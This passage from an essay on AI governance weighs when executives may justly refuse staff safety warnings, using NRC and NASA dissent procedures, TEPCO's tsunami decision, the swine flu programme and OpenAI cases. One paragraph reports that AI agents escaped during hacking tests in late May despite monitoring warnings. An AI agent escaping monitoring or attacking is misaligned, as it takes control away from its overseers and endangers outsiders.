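The NRC normally has to document its analysis before it orders an improvement to a reactor, but if the danger is urgent, it can act first and write up its reasons afterward. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an earlier version of its procedure, required managers to document their decision on a dissent, give it to the dissenter and keep it with the project's records.

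A written record shows what the leader knew at the time, so it can protect her if she made a good decision and had bad luck. It also keeps a failure to respond from being mistaken for a decision, as apparently happened at TEPCO in 2008.

Company lawyers may object that a written refusal will be the first thing a plaintiff asks for after an accident. This risk is real, and it could lead executives to decide by telephone instead. However, the same record would help directors show a Delaware court that they made an informed choice. A company could also require written refusals only for requests above a certain cost, so that managers don't have to write a memo about every extra test.

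### An appeal to someone independent

An NRC employee who disagrees with an established agency position can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of experts who had no part in the original decision reviews the opinion, and the employee has a say in forming the panel. A senior manager then gives the employee a written decision with reasons and sets dates for any follow-up work. The employee can appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners. At NASA, a dissenter can take the disagreement as high as the administrator.

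Appeals take time, which is a serious problem for AI companies. The NRC's directive on these opinions (NRC, 2023) set goals of 135 business days for a decision and another 77 for an appeal, about 42 weeks in all. An AI company could release a model and replace it in that time.

The process can probably be much faster. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) urged the NRC to speed it up and match the effort to the importance of the safety issue. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency now aims to resolve an opinion in 11 to 21 business days. Reviewers work on nothing else until they finish. Two trials of a related process for draft decisions averaged 7.5 business days. The NRC says the reviews will be just as thorough, but two trials are too few to show that.

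A quick appeal can also save managers time. Hyde and colleagues describe arguments that drag on because a manager has accepted a risk, the engineers still strongly disagree, and nobody has filed a formal dissent to settle the matter.

A more serious objection is that formal procedures may change very little. NASA had its dissent procedure throughout the Starliner flight, yet Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* reports that witnesses described yelling in meetings and a climate in which leaders ignored dissenting views. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a government watchdog group's review of American agencies, found few public cases where a dissent channel led to change. Successful appeals may get less publicity than failed ones, but a company still shouldn't assume that its channel works just because it exists. Whoever hears an appeal must be able to reverse the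 decision and must not depend on the executive who made it. At most AI companies, independent directors come closest to meeting both conditions.

### Four decisions judged by these conditions

Sakae Muto of TEPCO had good reason to order a study of the tsunami estimate in 2008. He doubted a specific premise, that a great earthquake could strike off Fukushima, and the government body that issued the forecast had itself given it a low grade for reliability. But he couldn't reverse his decision in time, because the study and a breakwater would both take years, and a tsunami could arrive within an hour of an earthquake. He also passed over cheaper protection that TEPCO could have installed in the meantime. Leaving the plant as it was during the study was therefore unjustified, whether or not a tsunami came.

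In the swine flu case, leaders accepted the warning. They could hardly have justified refusing to order the vaccine, since nobody had shown that the experts' estimates were wrong and vaccine ordered later might have arrived after the epidemic. Storing the doses would have been a reasonable choice, though not obviously the right one. It meets the conditions better, because a second outbreak would have been a clear sign to start vaccinating. But the programme took some ten weeks to vaccinate about 45 million people, and at that rate the rest of the country would have taken most of another year.

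Too little is public about OpenAI's Superalignment team to judge whether executives were justified in refusing its requests for computing power. Outsiders don't know what reasons the executives gave or which projects got the chips instead. OpenAI's public promise of 20% of its computing power weakens any argument that the chips cost too much. Under the backfit rule, the NRC doesn't have to weigh costs and benefits before making a reactor's owner keep a written commitment. By that standard, OpenAI's leaders should have openly changed the promise before refusing chips on grounds of cost. But the promise was so vague about timing that the refusals may not have broken it.

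On the available evidence, OpenAI wasn't justified in dismissing the warnings about monitoring. According to the employees, the executives replied about the schedule without disputing the danger, offering a cheaper safeguard or weighing a delay against the possible harm to outsiders. There is also no report of what would have changed the executives' minds, and the hacking tests continued even after the agents escaped in late May. Outsiders don't know whether the employees could have appealed to the board's safety committee. The executives may have had better reasons that they left out of the e-mails, but if they didn't, their refusal was unjustified even before any agent attacked anyone.

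### Risks to people who never agreed to them

On one view, an executive could meet all six conditions and still have no right to make the decision, because careful reasoning doesn't entitle her to accept a risk for other people. The man with the heart condition could accept an 8% chance of death for himself, and a surgeon would need his permission however good the odds were. An AI executive who accepts a small chance of a catastrophe accepts it for millions of strangers, most of whom have never heard of the decision. She may also make a great deal of money from it while they bear the loss.

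This is the strongest objection to the whole list, but a strict rule of consent would forbid nearly everything. Drivers, for example, put pedestrians at risk without asking them. Most people tolerate this because the risk from each driver is tiny, they benefit from cars themselves, and they can vote for the politicians who write the traffic laws. A catastrophic AI risk of 1% or 2% wouldn't be tiny, and the people who face it have had much less say.

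Delay also harms people who never agreed to it. Suppose a new AI system would speed up medical research enough to save 20,000 lives a year. A six-week delay would then lead to about 2,300 deaths. If a disaster would kill ten million people, the delay saves lives on average only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about one in 4,300. The executive can't ask everyone's permission, and either choice will expose some people to a harm or risk they would have refused.

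The harm caused by delay is a good reason not to give every stranger a veto, but it doesn't show that the executive should decide. She has a financial interest in going ahead, and neither the patients nor the possible victims can remove her if she chooses badly. When a decision affects large numbers of people who can't each agree to it, societies usually give it to public officials. A reactor's owner can argue with the NRC about expensive improvements but can't decide how much protection the public must have. Even this is an imperfect form of consent, because an American agency doesn't represent people in other countries.

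No public body has set a comparable minimum for frontier AI, so companies write their own. For risks that are small or fall mainly on the company, meeting the six conditions may be enough to justify a refusal. For a risk of mass death, meeting them can show that an executive reasoned well, but it doesn't give her the authority to accept the risk. Leaders lack that authority even when they fund everything their staff request. In the earlier example, the $500 million measure still leaves a 0.5% chance of a disaster, which nobody outside the company agreed to.
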